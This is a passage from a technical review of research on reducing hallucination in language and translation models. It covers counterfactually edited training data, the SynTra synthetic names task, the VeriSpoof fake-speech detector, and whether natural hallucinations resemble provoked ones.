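Here Mⱼ is 0 for a marked word and 1 for any other. Human judges rated 46.5% of the resulting summaries factual, compared with 37.4% after ordinary training. But any type of error that the detector misses stays in the targets, and the summariser still learns from it.

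### When edits hide other evidence

Training on narrow alterations can also make a model worse at handling what those alterations leave out. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how this happens in classification. Their "counterfactual" data differ slightly from the counterfactual examples described earlier, in that people edited each sentence just enough to change its correct label.

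In one example, the first sentence describes a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second, "The two children near the lady are eating something", follows from it. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", so the second sentence contradicts the first. A simple model trained on the original and edited versions learns to look only at the verb, because all the other words appear once with each label. It would miss the error if "two" were changed to "three".

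Joshi and He analyse the problem with a linear model, which can be reduced to three features. The label y is +1 or −1, with equal probability. Two features, r₁ and r₂, are reliable, with average values of ay and by. A third feature, s, has an average value of y in the training data but is unrelated to the label when the model is in use. Each feature also has random noise with a variance of 1. Let a² + b² = 1, and let m = a², which measures how much of the reliable signal r₁ carries. Trained on the original data, the model learns

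prediction = (a·r₁ + b·r₂ + s) / 3

whereas the best model that ignores s is

ideal prediction = (a·r₁ + b·r₂) / 2

Now suppose that an editor makes a copy of every example, changing r₁ to its typical value for the opposite label, reversing the label, and leaving r₂ and s alone. In the originals r₂ agrees with the label, and in the copies it disagrees equally strongly, so overall it has no correlation with the label. The same happens to s. The model learns

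prediction = a·r₁ / (1 + m)

The edits have removed the misleading feature, as intended, but they have also removed a reliable one. To see whether this is a good exchange, take the average squared difference from the ideal prediction when s is pure noise. Without edits it is 1/6, about 0.17. With edits it is

error = (1 − m) / [2(1 + m)]

which is 0.30 when m is 0.25 and 0.07 when m is 0.75. Editing only r₁ therefore helps when r₁ carries more than half of the reliable signal and does harm when it carries less. (The published proof omits a covariance term and puts the threshold at about 0.77.)

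The same calculation shows why varied edits help. If r₁ and r₂ are equally strong, editing only r₁ leaves the error at 0.17, no better than with no edits. If r₁ is edited in half of the copies and r₂ in the other half, both features keep some of their correlation with the label, and the error falls to about 0.05.

Joshi and He then tested real edits on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like the one about the pizza. Each training set had 1,400 examples. The baseline set contained only unedited examples, while each of the others combined 700 originals with 700 copies that had all received the same type of edit. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, on each type of edit.

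| Training edits | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

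Training on replaced words improved accuracy on replaced words and lowered it on every other type of edit. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases lowered accuracy less, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with several others.

The harm depends on how much of the training data is edited. In a larger version of the experiment, with 7,000 examples of which 10% were edited copies, training on insertions left accuracy on negation unchanged at 77.3%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited, and training on one type of edit often helped with other types. Training on replaced words raised accuracy on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8% and improved results on every other type of edit. *Random Text Perturbations Work, but not Always* (Wang, 2022)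 reports a similar pattern for random edits to pairs of questions. The edits lowered average accuracy from 65.4% to 63.4% when classifiers had 10,000 original English pairs, but raised it from 77.2% to 77.9% when they had 260,000.

To test whether more varied edits help, Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added types of edit one at a time. Accuracy rose on MNLI, a different dataset for the same task. They added the types in only one order, starting with insertions, so some of the gain may come from which types they added rather than how many. Even when trained on all the edited data, RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MNLI, compared with 73.8% when trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

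Edits can also introduce a new shortcut. Editors often created a contradiction by adding a negative word, so the model trained on their edits relied more on such words. On MNLI examples that contain a negative word but no contradiction, its accuracy was 55.7%, against 63.3% for the model trained without edits. Negative examples could teach a summariser a similar shortcut if many of them are made by inserting "not".

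Joshi and He studied classifiers, but the mechanism doesn't depend on classification. A generator that trains only on replaced names might learn to copy names accurately but become less sensitive to whether the source negates the statements containing them. Results on the larger datasets suggest that enough ordinary examples would prevent most of this harm, though they wouldn't necessarily teach the model to handle negation.

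### Names on a list

A generator can sometimes learn to hallucinate less from a task very unlike its real one. *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones, Palangi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called SynTra, which gives models a list of random names and asks for, say, the first five whose first name begins with E. A model can't recall a random list, so the answer depends entirely on the source, as it does with a counterfactual passage. A program can also check the answer easily, since any name that isn't on the list is a hallucination.

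The models were Orca and Vicuna, both based on Meta's Llama with 13 billion parameters. Before training, they gave the exact answer less than 1% of the time, and fewer than 17% of their answers used only names on the list.

The researchers compared two ways to train on 100,000 of these prompts. The first adjusts all of the model's weights. The second adjusts only the system message, the general instruction that comes before a user's request, such as "You are a helpful AI assistant". Training can't change words by small amounts, so the researchers added adjustable vectors to the end of the message. The model processes these vectors as it would words, although they don't correspond to any.

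Some runs also used reference data, 50,000 prompts based on ordinary reading-comprehension questions. Here the model had to keep its original behaviour, whatever it was. The combined objective is

loss = α · (loss on the names task) + (1 − α) · (change in outputs on the reference data)

with α set to 0.5. The table shows how often the models then hallucinated on three real tasks: answering search queries from web pages, summarising meetings, and writing clinical reports from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4 judged the outputs, and any unsupported content counted as a hallucination.

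| Model and training | Search answers | Meetings | Clinical reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, untrained | 12.2% | 18.1% | 47.0% | 25.8% |
| Orca, all weights | 23.7% | 24.8% | 45.4% | 31.3% |
| Orca, all weights, reference data | 19.6% | 28.0% | 47.0% | 31.5% |
| Orca, system message | 9.9% | 16.2% | 44.8% | 23.6% |
| Orca, system message, reference data | 10.5% | 15.8% | 28.6% | 18.3% |
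| Vicuna, untrained | 26.2% | 31.4% | 50.2% | 35.9% |
| Vicuna, all weights | 51.3% | 56.9% | 66.3% | 58.2% |
| Vicuna, all weights, reference data | 21.1% | 29.4% | 50.5% | 33.7% |
| Vicuna, system message | 26.2% | 35.7% | 83.1% | 48.3% |
| Vicuna, system message, reference data | 24.6% | 33.3% | 42.3% | 33.4% |

Orca's results are good evidence that transfer across tasks is possible. With the tuned system message and reference data, its hallucination rate fell on all three real tasks, although the training contained no meetings or medical conversations. Adjusting all the weights worked better on the names task but increased Orca's average hallucination rate on the real tasks. So success on the altered data can be a poor guide to results on other tasks, even when the training examples are the same.

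Jones and colleagues think that full training picks up more accidental features of the names task. For example, none of the correct answers contained a line break, and trained models generally used fewer line breaks. A model that avoids line breaks might write "The items are:" and stop. The reference data reversed much of this change, and presumably did the same for other, unmeasured accidental features. Training only the system message also limits what training can change, but it didn't protect Vicuna without reference data.

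The results for Vicuna are much weaker. Its average fell by only 2.5 points, its meeting summaries became slightly worse, and the improvement in search answers was about as large as the margin of error. The researchers chose the training settings using Orca alone, which may explain part of the difference.

A model can also hallucinate less by writing less, so Jones and colleagues counted medical terms in the clinical reports. In Orca's reports, the average number of unsupported terms (those absent from the conversation) fell from 9.9 to 8.0, while supported terms fell only from 17.2 to 16.9. Vicuna's reports lost more of their useful detail, with supported terms falling from 17.6 to 15.0. When the researchers adjusted all of Vicuna's weights without reference data, its reports averaged only 0.2 supported terms.

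It isn't clear why the names task works. The researchers first considered having models reverse a sentence or interleave two sentences, but dropped both because the models' mistakes didn't look like hallucinations. They didn't test whether training on those tasks would have transferred, which would be interesting to know because reversed sentences helped translation systems handle unfamiliar domains.

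### Edits in unfamiliar wording

In *VeriSpoof*, Xiao and Dang (2026) deliberately left some types of edit out of training. Their audio language model judges whether a recording contains fake speech. Before giving its verdict, it writes its findings, including the times of any synthetic speech. Such a model could decide from the audio alone and write findings to match, without basing its verdict on them.

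To prevent this, Xiao and Dang took the training examples with written findings and reversed the finding about synthetic speech in 20% of them. For a fake recording, the text might state that no segment is synthetic, and the correct verdict then becomes "genuine". Only the verdict counts towards the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write false findings. This is like a counterfactual example, with the model's own findings in place of the passage.

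The researchers then tested edits the model had not trained on. When they reversed the finding in new wording, the verdict matched the reversed finding 99.5% of the time, compared with 73.8% for a model without this training. When they inserted a synthetic segment into the findings, the verdict matched it in every case. The verdict never changed when they contradicted statements about background noise and other recording conditions, which shouldn't affect it.

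This transfer is nearly perfect, but the test cases are similar to the training cases. In all of these tests, the correct verdict follows from the rule that a recording is fake if the findings mention a synthetic segment. The model learned to apply this rule to new wording. It didn't have to recognise a new kind of evidence, as a detector trained on swapped names must when it is tested on invented events.

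The study's measure of agreement between the verdict and the findings also doesn't show whether the findings match the recording. If the model writes down a segment that isn't there, the verdict will now follow that mistake. This is a real possibility, since on one set of recordings with many short fake segments, the overlap between the stated and true segments was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

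### Do natural hallucinations resemble the ones that researchers provoke?

A model that resists every alteration researchers can think of might still hallucinate on ordinary inputs for other reasons. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, argue that translation research has relied too much on conditions that make hallucinations more common, such as perturbed sentences and unfamiliar domains. They trained a German-to-English system without adding artificial noise to the data and had it translate about 1.3 million ordinary sentences that had passed a quality filter. They then used various detection methods to select 3,415 translations, many of them suspicious, for professional translators to check. Only 294 were hallucinations, and 60% were correct.

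Several tools from earlier research did badly on these translations. One detector was trained on artificial data, made by replacing some words of a translation with a language model's suggestions. Most of the translations it flagged were correct, and it was one of the worst methods for finding hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues call it "unfit for natural hallucinations". A rule similar to the one used in perturbation tests, which checks for almost no overlap with a reference translation, flagged two of the 1.3 million sentences. The best method that needs no reference was the translation system's own average log-probability per token, which tended to be low when the system hallucinated.

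Their definition of hallucination explains some of this. They count translations that are largely detached from the source or that repeat themselves as hallucinations, but count wrong names or dates as ordinary errors. The failed detector had trained on small replacements of that kind. The definition doesn't explain why the detector flagged so many correct translations, though.

The results also weaken one link between natural hallucinations and memorised training sentences. Raunak and colleagues had found that models trained on mismatched pairs often copied a whole training target. Guerreiro and colleagues found only four exact copies among 44 different translations that had no connection to their source. Many of the others contained long phrases common in the training data, so memory may still play a less obvious part.

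*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* provides opposing evidence, having found that hallucinations under perturbation share internal signs with natural ones. The researchers altered 50,000 English sentences by misspelling words, capitalising them or inserting a token at the start. They kept the cases in which a reasonable Chinese translation turned into an unrelated one, which gave them 2,200 pairs of good and hallucinated translations.

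The hallucinations differed from normal translations in two ways. A small group of source words supplied most of the source's influence, and the same words kept it as the model wrote each new word. In a normal translation, the influence moves through the source as the translation proceeds. For hallucinations that weren't just repeated phrases, the measure of whether the same words kept their influence differed from normal by more than two standard deviations.

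The researchers then built a detector from these patterns and tested it on natural hallucinations labelled by people, in English-to-Chinese and German-to-English translation. It was more accurate than detectors based on large pre-trained models and more robust to a change of domain.

The two findings may differ because the detectors learned from different kinds of error. The one that failed learned from text that a program had corrupted, while the successful one used signs from a translation system that made its own errors after its input was changed. Provoked hallucinations may therefore resemble natural ones inside the model, even if corrupted text doesn't resemble either. This fits the other evidence that a model's own errors are often better training material than invented ones.

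Natural hallucinations also seem to be unstable. Small changes to the source can cause them, and small changes to the network often remove them. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations that the log-probability method had flagged and had the system translate each source ten more times, with a random part of the network switched off each time. When an automatic quality measure picked the best version, the share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to about a third. Translations with no connection to the source were the hardest to repair.

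But similar symptoms don't guarantee that one remedy works for both. A direct test would train one system with perturbed sentences and another without them, then have people count the hallucinations in each system's translations of ordinary text. People would have to check many translations because hallucinations are rare. Guerreiro and colleagues cite rates of 0.2% to 2% for text similar to the training data. At 0.2%, 10,000 translations would contain about 20 hallucinations, and a method that halved the rate would prevent only about ten.
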